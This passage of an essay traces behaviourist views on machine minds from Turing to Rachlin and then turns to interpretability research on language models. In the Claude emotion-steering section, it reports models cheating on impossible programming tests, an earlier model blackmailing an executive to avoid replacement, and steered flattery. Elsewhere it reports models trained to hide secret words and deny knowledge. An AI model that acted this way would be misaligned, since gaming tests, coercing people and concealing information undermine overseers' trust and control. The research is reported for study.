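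Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant had to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. During the wait, the researchers could decode which arrows she had seen, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. Decoding failed when she had only one arrow to remember, and when she had to remember a drawn line requiring similar movements. In another task, two people counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers rose as the count went on. The researchers decoded each number separately so that a language model could not supply the order. They found no such rise when the participants silently said ordinary sentences.

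In these tasks, the experimenters knew roughly what a person would be saying silently, so nobody had to confirm it. They did not know this when people thought freely. Kunz and colleagues declined to publish what the decoder produced when people thought about their favourite quotations, because they could not tell whether it matched what those people were thinking. Baum's objection holds in such cases. Researchers could weaken it by having each participant tell an assistant the quotation in advance and keeping it from whoever runs the decoder. This would still be testimony, but the participant would give it before seeing the screen and could not later disown the thought as Baum's defendant does.

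## Behaviourists on whether a machine has a mind, 1950 to 2012

Engineers can inspect every part of a computer, but they still have to decide which of its inner events, if any, count as thoughts. The British mathematician Alan Turing avoided that decision in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game.

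Big Questions Online's *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?* explains that a judge in the game exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to work out which is which. The computer passes if judges are wrong often enough over many rounds. Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, and he chose typed messages because he saw no point in penalising a machine for its looks or voice. Aubrey Daniels International's *If It Acts Like a Human, Then It Must be a Human* quotes his prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

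Turing answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine, according to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*. One came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of what it thought and felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, nobody could know that other people think. He wrote that people normally avoid arguing about this for ever by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

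But people have more evidence than conversation that others have minds, since they also share a kind of body and an evolutionary history. *Consciousness* points out that computers have a radically different architecture and origin from living organisms, which makes it harder to tell whether they feel anything. Turing's reply shows that we cannot demand certainty, but not that good conversation is equally good evidence of a mind in a machine and in a person.

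Turing was also less of a behaviourist than the game suggests. He accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still lose the game, so he did not define thought as success in it, and he acknowledged some mystery in consciousness. Goncalves (2020) argues that Turing believed the mind was real and mechanical, hoped to copy it in a machine, and meant the game only as a thought experiment.

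### Skinner's men and McCarthy's thermostat

In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner wrote, "The real question is not whether machines think but whether men do." He added that the mystery around a thinking machine already surrounds a thinking man. We can't say what a machine would lack without thinking unless we can say what thinking adds to an account of what a person does.

In a 2012 foreword to Skinner's book, David Palmer distinguishes two kinds of behaviour. Some behaviour takes shape gradually because its consequences reinforce it, while other behaviour follows a rule and can be right the first time, as when a driver obeys the instruction to turn left at the church. This distinction bears on an objection a behaviourist might still raise, that computers only follow instructions. People behave in both ways, so following instructions does not separate them from machines. Machines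 also don't have to be limited to following instructions. Palmer writes that a program that varied its behaviour and kept what worked could in principle produce any sequence of behaviour within the program's limits.

The American computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", also wanted to demystify mental words, though he was not a behaviourist. In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), he proposed that we can legitimately say a machine believes or wants something when the remark expresses "the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". He thought such remarks were useful when they helped someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

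McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said he was partly trying to provoke people who considered it sloppy to describe machines this way. He expected such descriptions to be more useful for complicated programs, where even someone who has the code may not be able to observe what state the program is in.

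The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that a theory is refuted if it implies that thermostats have beliefs. McCarthy's own condition, that ascribing a belief to a machine should give the same information as ascribing it to a person, suggests a milder criticism. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, she may shut the window, fetch a jumper or complain to the landlord, and she may change her mind when someone shows her a thermometer. If the thermostat "believes" that the room is too cold, it just turns on the heating. Ascribing the belief to the thermostat therefore gives only a little of the information that ascribing it to Anna does.

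### What Rachlin's machine would need

In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson, named after the company's first chief executive rather than the behaviourist, won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* The next year, in "Making IBM's Computer, Watson, Human", published in *The Behavior Analyst*, Howard Rachlin asked what else the computer would need to be human. His premise was that being human means behaving and functioning in society as humans do. Since he held that mental states are long patterns of overt behaviour, he concluded that a computer could have all of them. He considered its appearance and internal materials incidental.

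The quiz machine was a long way from this, because it could do little except answer questions. Rachlin called its imagined successor Watson II.

To perceive, Watson II would have to tell things apart, with either eyes or cameras, and act accordingly. Rachlin's *Teleological behaviourism or what it means to imagine a lion* extends this view to a pair of twins. Jill has normal colour vision, but Jack was born with crossed connections, so that green light activates the brain mechanism that red light activates in other people, and vice versa. On Rachlin's theory, Jack sees green when he looks at grass, provided he sorts paints, stops at traffic lights and chooses ripe tomatoes as Jill does. Many philosophers would wonder whether he sees red instead.

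Rachlin's account of imagination is stranger. He says that to imagine something is to behave in its absence as one normally would in its presence. In a passage reproduced by Dead Wild Roses (2018), someone asks two people in a room to imagine a lion. One closes her eyes and describes its mane and tail, while the other runs out screaming. Rachlin says that only the one who runs is imagining a lion, and that the other is imagining a film of one. But a man who wrongly believes that there is a lion in the room also runs out screaming, and he isn't imagining anything. Rachlin could reply that the two runners behave differently later, since the mistaken one will report the lion. That may be so, but the definition then has to cover much more behaviour than running.

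To be in pain, Watson II would have to do more than cry out when something hit it. It would have to favour a damaged hand for days, seek help, and sometimes put up with the damage to get something it wanted more. Love would require a pattern of behaviour lasting years. Suppose a woman learns from an X-ray that her husband of twenty years is a robot. He has nursed her through illness, quarrelled with her and made up. On Rachlin's theory, the X-ray gives her no reason to think that he never loved her, though discovering that he has a second family in another town might.

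Rachlin thought self-control and altruism mattered most. In an earlier abstract, he had described altruism as a pattern that may be worth having even though each act in it leaves the person worse off. The selfish option looks better at every choice, so people benefit only if they commit to the pattern instead of deciding case by case. A machine that gave away money once would not be altruistic, just as a smoker who refuses one cigarette has not given up smoking.

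As an example of consciousness, Rachlin described someone sitting quietly and listening to a Mozart quartet. An observer could relate the listener's behaviour to the notes, then to the melodies, the whole quartet, Mozart's works and finally music in general. In *Our Overt Behavior Makes Us Human*, his reply to four commentaries on the article, Rachlin (2012) claimed that the more abstract descriptions come closer to the person's consciousness. Those descriptions might well show how much music means to her, but they would be a poor guide to whether she heard the slow movement that evening or spent it worrying about something else.

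### The four commentaries

The psychologist Jack McDowell argued that to count as human, a machine must have first-person conscious experience as well as human behaviour. He called Rachlin's position eliminative materialism, meaning that it removes such experience from the world that science describes. Rachlin agreed that he would drop the inner feel of consciousness from scientific discussion, but insisted that consciousness itself is real, because a pattern is at least as real as its parts.

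McDowell had quoted Searle's view that brain activity and experience are two levels of description of one thing, like a piston's molecules and its solidity. Rachlin thought this was almost right, and that Searle only had to replace brain activity with overt behaviour. Descartes had reason to look inside the head because he believed the soul was there. Rachlin asked why, without a soul, the physical side of consciousness should be in the brain. Some societies had put the mind in the heart.

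Scott Smith's case gives a better reason than Descartes's. In 1946 he remained conscious after curare had stopped his overt behaviour, but a general anaesthetic, which acts on the brain, would have made him unconscious.

McDowell also suggested two laboratory tests as alternatives to what Rachlin called the "tough Turing test", which covers sensation, perception, imagination, thought and emotions such as love and fear. One was mental rotation, in which people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, and the other was picking the odd one out from a set of pictures. Rachlin answered that engineers could easily build a machine to pass both, and that nobody would consider it human if it failed the tough test. He thought it would violate "our common morality" to deny that a machine was human if it passed the tough test but failed these two. He was right that the laboratory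 tests are too easy. But passing any test, including Rachlin's own, would not answer McDowell's question about experience unless one already accepts that experience is behaviour.

Henry Schlinger, a behaviour analyst, was closer to Skinner. In "What would it be like to be IBM's computer, Watson?", he agreed with Rachlin that consciousness lies in behaviour, not in the mechanism behind it, but he counted silent speech as behaviour. People learn to answer questions such as "What are you doing?" and "How are you feeling?", then keep describing their actions and sensations to themselves. Schlinger thought this running description is what people mean by subjective experience. He thought the quiz machine would be "handicapped" because it had no private world to describe. Even Watson II could not say how it felt unless it had senses directed at its own body.

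Rachlin replied that silent speech is part of the mechanism. Suppose his wife asks what he thought of the people they met at dinner, and he says they were a pair of creeps. He is talking about the people, not about a sentence he had just said to himself. This is a good point about what the remark refers to, but it doesn't show what produced it. If Rachlin had muttered "creeps" to himself in the taxi, the muttering might have helped settle his opinion even though his answer wasn't about it.

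He also argued that Schlinger faced a regress. If consciousness is the perception of inner speech, then either that perception is just nerve activity or something must perceive it, and so on until only a soul is left. Schlinger can stop the regress at the first step, because Skinner had treated seeing as something a person does, and a person who responds to silent words does not also need to perceive the response.

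Rachlin himself treats such reports as predictions. People ask how someone feels because they want to know what that person will do next, and a speaker who says "I am angry" is predicting their own behaviour from what they have done in similar circumstances. As with beliefs, an onlooker may know better than the speaker. If Watson II said it was in pain but kept lifting boxes with the damaged hand, its owner could fairly disagree.

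William Hutchison's commentary, "The central role for behavior analysis in modern robotics, and vice versa", was about building such machines. Its title claims that the two fields need each other. Rachlin agreed that robotics needs behaviour analysis, but not that behaviour analysis needs robotics. He compared behaviour analysts with people who use chairs. A carpenter has to know what a chair is for, but people can sit on one without knowing how to work a lathe. The comparison holds only while the chair or robot works. Knowing something about wood helps when a chair leg cracks, just as knowing something about how a robot is built helps when it starts to behave oddly after a fall.

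Hutchison identified thinking with talking to oneself, but Rachlin denied that silent speech is either necessary or sufficient for thought. Psychologists measure how quickly a reward loses value for someone as the wait for it gets longer, and the resulting curve helps to identify addicts. Rachlin advised roboticists against programming such a curve into a robot, because people discount money at one rate and food or cars at others, and because the curve measures self-control rather than producing it. He would instead give the robot the capacity to develop broader patterns of behaviour over its lifetime.

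In "Nonneurocognitive extended consciousness", Wojcik and Chemero argued that consciousness extends beyond the brain to include a person's dealings with the environment. They described experiments in which people steer a cursor with a mouse while counting backwards, and the experimenters record their heart rate, breathing and sweating. Rachlin liked the work but not the recordings, which he thought led away from consciousness. He suggested measuring more behaviour instead, such as how people trade success at one task for success at the other when the rewards change.

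### Two machines that behave alike

Rachlin wrote that the mechanism behind Watson II's behaviour might or might not resemble a human nervous system. If mental states are patterns of overt behaviour, two machines that behave alike throughout their existence have the same mental states, whatever is inside them.

Block's lookup-table machine, which finds its replies in a list of prepared conversations, would fail Rachlin's test because it can only converse, and only for an hour. But one can imagine a larger table that gives a robot a suitable movement or remark for every possible series of sights, sounds and touches in an eighty-year life. Nobody could build it, but Block's answer to that objection applies here too, because Rachlin's theory is also an account of what a mental state is.

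The robot would nurse a sick wife, limp on a damaged foot and resist temptation, each time just by reading the next line of its table. On Rachlin's theory, it would love, suffer and have self-control. He might object that the robot never developed these patterns through its own experience. But he recommended the capacity to develop as a way of getting a robot to behave like a human, not as part of what makes it human. A robot whose table already contained the finished behaviour would not need that capacity.

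Rachlin could accept this conclusion and fall back on his moral argument that it would seem monstrous to ignore the groans of something that had behaved like a person for decades. But people can have a duty to treat a machine well without being sure that it feels. In *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2003), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad holds that robots with all our behavioural capacities probably can feel, but that nobody can ever be certain. Someone who agrees with Harnad has a strong reason to answer the groans. If they then open the robot and find only a table, they also have a reason to reconsider how likely it is that the robot feels pain, whereas for Rachlin the table is no evidence either way.

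Skinner's position appears to differ from Rachlin's, although this is an inference from his account of toothache, not something he said about machines. Suppose trainers use rewards to teach two robots to say "my elbow aches" whenever an elbow joint overheats. One robot has a heat sensor inside the joint, and the other gets the joint's temperature from a camera in the workshop ceiling. The first robot is responding to something inside itself that normally only it responds to, which is how Skinner described a private event, while the second is responding to something that anyone with the same camera could observe.

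If the camera never fails, the two robots may behave identically for as long as they exist. Rachlin would then have to say that both were in pain or that neither was. Skinner could say that their reports had different causes, and an engineer could confirm this by covering the camera, which would stop only the second robot's reports. This test would show what each robot had been responding to, but not whether either felt pain in its elbow.

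## Whether the inner states of language models affect what they do

Researchers can change a language model's internal state while keeping its input the same, an experiment Skinner could not run on a person's thoughts.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains how a language model works. The model splits a text such as "New Orleans is in" into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. At each of many layers, it mixes in information from earlier tokens and computes a new list for each token, called its activation. From the last token's activation at the last layer, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses billions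 of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in training by repeatedly adjusting them slightly so that the model predicts real text better.

Researchers can look up any activation, but it consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers, so they find information in it with a probe, which is a small classifier. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translation program that accepts English or French. Researchers record its activations for many sentences and train the probe to guess each sentence's language from the activations alone. If the probe learns to guess well, the activations contain information about the language.

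### Information that a model does not use

A probe can detect something in a model even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that set one label to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the value of the first label. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, usually failed. When it answered with a wrong word from the candidate list, a probe could still find the right word in its last layer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

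Karim and colleagues almost eliminated the failures by repeating the correct value closer to the question. In one test with long filler, this raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The remedy fits Skinner's approach, since it changed only the model's environment.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in pictures. Probes could find the count in certain activations in the last layer, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that a sufficiently powerful probe can score well by exploiting noise when the information is absent.

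To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke its activations down into thousands of component patterns. They ranked the patterns by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top patterns appeared on both lists.

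Removing patterns that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing patterns that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The flips did not make the model more honest. In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the patterns had apparently been pushing the model towards "True".

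### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square grid and turn over any opposing discs they trap. Whether a move is legal depends on where each player's discs are. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or the board.

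At its best, the network made legal moves 99.99% of the time. Li and colleagues then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the ways a game can unfold, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. Yetman argues that a lookup table like the one Block imagined could not have done this, because it would have had no entries for the missing games.

Nanda and colleagues followed this up in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained simple probes on the activations to classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes succeeded. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs instead, and had needed more complicated probes. Nanda and colleagues then changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding numbers to the activations. The list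 of moves given to the network stayed the same, but it now predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

They also found that late in a game the network often worked out its next move before it had worked out the state of the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network hardly needs the board state. Information about the board can therefore guide the network's choice early in a game and make no difference to it later.

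*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the board's layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one version of the rules. The probes for two versions were only moderately similar, but researchers could use one version's probe to alter the network's representation of the board in the other about as well as with that version's own probe. Similarity between inner states is evidently a poor guide to whether they function the same way.

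### What "use" requires

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an inner state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the state is logically consistent and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities or arithmetic.
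- **Use:** the model tends to use the state "in a role appropriate for belief" when it works out its output.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested some probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

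To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, researchers could take a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain and push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state as a belief. In general, a model should do better at its tasks when its beliefs are true. But this also applies to a model that is trying to deceive someone, so researchers have to know the model's aim before they can say how changing a belief should affect its behaviour. The same problem made behavioural definitions of thirst circular, but here it only makes the test harder to design.

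Yetman's account covers any inner representation, not just beliefs. On this account, an inner state represents something, such as a square on the board, if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the square, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave reliably in ways that concern the square, and the state is one of the causes of that behaviour. Yetman says these conditions are enough for representation, but leaves open whether all are necessary.

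Yetman uses a map of Toronto to illustrate what counts as using information. Someone who mops up milk with the map uses the paper but not the information, while someone who navigates with it upside down does use the information, even though they get lost. A model can therefore use information unsuccessfully, but changing the state that is supposed to carry the information must change the model's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is supposed to represent. If removing a model's supposed information about grammar only makes it confuse dogs with horses, researchers have misidentified the state.

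A negative result, in which removing a state leaves the model's answer unchanged, is harder to interpret than a positive one. The model may use that state even if another state produces the same answer without it. Similarly, if lightning and a kitchen fire both set a house alight, preventing one would not save the house.

These are conditions for calling an activation a belief or a representation, and an activation that fails them still exists. Qwen2.5-3B's last layer contained the right answer even though the model failed to give it. A probe responded to that answer, so it had an effect on something, but not the effect on the model's output that would justify saying the model believed it.

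### Steering Claude's emotion concepts

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a much larger test in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should have been apparent, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left one list of numbers for each emotion, which they treated as a direction in the space of possible activations.

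The directions also responded to texts that did not name an emotion. In one check, a user reported taking a painkiller for back pain, and the researchers varied only the number of milligrams. Activations along the emotion directions changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting it, as the model ran. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities, and the researchers gave each activity a chess-style rating based on how often it won. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

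They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report this or cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test cases. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. Going from strongly subtracting "calm" to strongly adding it lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

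In another test, an earlier version of the model played an AI system at a company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. (The final version too often recognised this as a test and never blackmailed the executive.) The table gives the results for this test and for one of the programming tasks, in which the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The added or subtracted direction was 5% as large as a typical activation.

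| | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | Less "desperate" or more "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the adding task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blackmailed the executive | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |

The effects often matched the emotion in detail. Adding a little "angry" made blackmail more common, but adding a lot made it rarer, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to flatter. When a user claimed to paint the future, the model normally suggested testing this by sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With "loving" added, it encouraged the user not to fear the gift.

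The model's behaviour sometimes changed without a change in tone. In one run of the adding task with extra "desperate", the model calmly noticed that the test lists followed a simple pattern and wrote code that checked ten entries and assumed the rest. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign of emotion in the text. When they subtracted "calm" instead, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. The calm run is only one example, and in the blackmail test extra "desperate" did make the model's reasoning frantic. But it shows that tone can be a bad guide to a model's inner state. The model also cheats in 30% of runs without steering, and a reader who saw it cheat in the calm run could not have told that run from one of those.

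Steering shows that a state can change behaviour, but not that it normally does, because the researchers may have pushed the activations to levels that never occur otherwise. Other findings make it more likely that the state also affects behaviour in ordinary use. Without steering, the "desperate" direction was more active on the versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail, and in a programming run its activity rose as the model's attempts failed and dropped once a trick had worked. Subtracting the direction also eliminated behaviour that the model showed without steering.

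Sofroniew and colleagues describe the directions as representing concepts of emotions, and do not claim that Claude feels anything. They use "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a human influenced by an emotion and that depends on these concepts. The same directions also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. They track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

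Claude differs from a novelist writing about a desperate gambler, though a sceptic might say that both have only the concept of desperation. The novelist does not act as the gambler does, whereas Claude acts by writing what its character, the AI assistant, says and does, so whatever makes the character cheat makes Claude cheat. A functionalist could add that Claude's state fills part of desperation's role, since failure strengthens it and it leads to rash actions. Whether that is enough to make it desperation is as unclear as it was for Strawson's weather watchers, whose states also fill only part of the usual role.

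### Finding beliefs in behaviour

Other researchers ascribe beliefs to language models without looking inside them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment will turn out. For each patient, for example, a model had to estimate the probability of disease, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse bets.

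Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. Like thirst in the invented example of rats that drink and press levers, z has to account for every connection between the answers. For a yes-or-no question, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

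where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)) and β is positive. The model becomes more likely to say yes as z rises, and α and β fix the point at which it says yes half the time.

The prompts often specified the probability at which the model should switch from no to yes. In one, the model was offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. If z is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2z is greater than 1 − z, or when z is above one third. In another, the model was told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and in a third, it was told to say yes if the probability was above 33.3%. A model that has one belief and follows instructions should switch at the same point in all three versions.

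Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The strongest models also came closest to switching at the right point, while weaker ones often required more certainty before betting. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

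z may describe the patient rather than the model. An old patient with diabetes might get a "yes" to every question just because each answer responds to the same medical record. Smolin and Wilder partly addressed this problem in a further experiment. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, so the models' answers vary together for reasons that are not in the medical record. But the reasoning is text that anyone can read, and a behaviourist could count it as part of the environment for the next answer, like a person's notes on paper.

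Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Yetman explains why behaviour can leave this open. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school, and she has never driven there from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. Language models also take such shortcuts. BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly by assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other. By that rule, "the man bit the dog" follows from "the dog bit the man".

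Block's machine presents the same problem. If someone with settled opinions about kidneys had written its table, it would pass Smolin and Wilder's tests without having any opinion of its own. That matters to people asking what a belief is. BERT's shortcut also matters to people who only want to predict behaviour, because it gives wrong answers as soon as the test sentences change.

A behaviourist can reply that we expose a shortcut by watching more behaviour, for instance after closing one of the roads on Maha's route. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research on the insides of models cannot do without behavioural evidence. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Both states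 guide what the lawyer says in court, and both may be consistent, so a probe could easily confuse them. Friedman and Duede would tell them apart by varying the evidence and the stakes, since a belief should respond to the evidence and an acceptance may change with the stakes.

Friedman and Duede compare research on language models with research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces signals that cover a small part of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models in the same way, by varying the prompts, the tools a model can use and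 the length of the conversation it can draw on. They still consider work on models' internal workings useful.

Their criticism is justified for probes but less so for steering. Sofroniew and colleagues measured cheating, blackmail and flattery each time they changed an activation, and testing whether a model uses a state requires observing what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because their behaviour was so limited, but models now write and run code, search the web and send emails. The best test to distinguish belief from acceptance would probably combine the two approaches by raising the stakes and checking whether the activation changes or only the decision does.

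### What naming the state adds

Skinner's three-link argument seems to fit language models better than it fit rats. The prompt and the weights fix the activations, and the activations fix the probabilities of the next token. Chance enters only when a program picks a token. This chain has no weak link like the one in the hungry and thirsty mice, so a psychologist of machines could apparently leave out the "desperate" state and relate the prompt directly to the cheating.

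A language model's weights are inside it, just as its activations are. To predict its output without using anything inside it, one would have to work from the prompt and the training text alone, and nobody can do that without training the model again. Even someone who has the weights can predict the output only by running the model, which means computing the activations along the way. They could do this without naming any of the activations.

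The label "desperate" serves some of the purpose Neal Miller wanted thirst to serve, which was to link several causes to several effects. Failed tests, a threat of replacement and a shrinking allowance of text all activate "desperate", and adding "desperate" increases both cheating and blackmail. If "desperate" works as a single variable, two situations that activate it equally should have the same effect on cheating, other things being equal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it could easily be false, since "calm" and "angry" affect the same behaviour.

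Researchers can also use the name to decide what to change. They can alter a language model's inner state directly, which Skinner objected that nobody could do. Steering raised the rate of cheating from 30% to 100%, or lowered it to zero, without any change to the weights or the wording of the adding task. A rule that relates only prompts to behaviour must predict the same rate in all three cases.

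Skinner could still trace the state to the model's history. Sofroniew and colleagues think that Claude acquired its emotion concepts mostly in the first phase of training, when it learned to predict text written by people. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that keeps track of characters' emotions predicts better. Later training, which turned the model into an assistant, made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, but mostly kept the earlier pattern. This history explains why the state exists and why it leads to cheating rather than, for example, politeness.

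A model's behaviour can be explained by both its training and its activations, just as a rat's drinking can be explained by both a day without water and its thirst neurons. The training explanation gives developers another way to intervene. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, but did not test, including more stories in the training text in which people or AI systems cope well under pressure. If a model trained on such stories still had a "desperate" direction, but adding it no longer led to cheating, that would be good evidence that the link between the two came from the training text.

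## Whether the inner states of language models can be observed and confirmed

To decode a person's silent speech, researchers need electrodes in the brain, which pick up only a small part of what the brain is doing. Anyone who runs a language model can record every activation exactly. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, calls this step trivial, but adds that nobody can reliably read the recording as one reads a sentence. Language models therefore don't pose the problem of access that troubled Skinner, but researchers still have to work out what a recording means and how to confirm their answer.

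### Secret words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) wrote prompts for the oracle that contained a row of placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, they added one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. The examples asked what instructions the other model had been following, yes-or-no questions about the text it was processing, or which words came just before or after the recorded passage.

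The researchers had text that contained the answers to all these training questions. To test whether an oracle could find something that was not in the text, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of a model, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They recorded a copy's activations on prompts that did not mention the word and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations.

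*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses this test because it has an exact answer that can be known without asking the model. The four oracles were right in 17% to 65% of cases. Their stated confidence was useless as a guide to whether they were right, and one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the same word came back was a better guide.

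Baum asked who could corroborate his antiprivacy machine if its wearer denied the thought on the screen. Another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests comes close to that situation, though the comparison is an inference and the test was not about Baum's views. Its models had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Torrielli and colleagues report that the oracle almost always identifies the assumed gender correctly. Onlookers can discount the model's denial because researchers trained the information into the model.

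That also limits the test, because someone who suspects an ordinary model of hiding something has no record of what was put there. A secret taught in a short extra round of training may also leave unusually clear traces, though the models Karvonen and colleagues used were also trained on ordinary conversation to reduce that risk. Looking inside a model is not always the best method. On one of three tests of hidden knowledge, the oracle did worse than the best purely behavioural method, having the model complete a phrase like "The secret is".

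### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and has to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z is the text and r(z) is the rebuilt version, training tries to minimise the average of

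‖h − r(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the copy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout method. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a description of it is accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the share of variation among activations that the reconstructions recovered. A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

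This objective does not require the text to be readable, or even true. The verbalizer writes English because it was first trained on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and because a penalty limits how far it drifts from that style.

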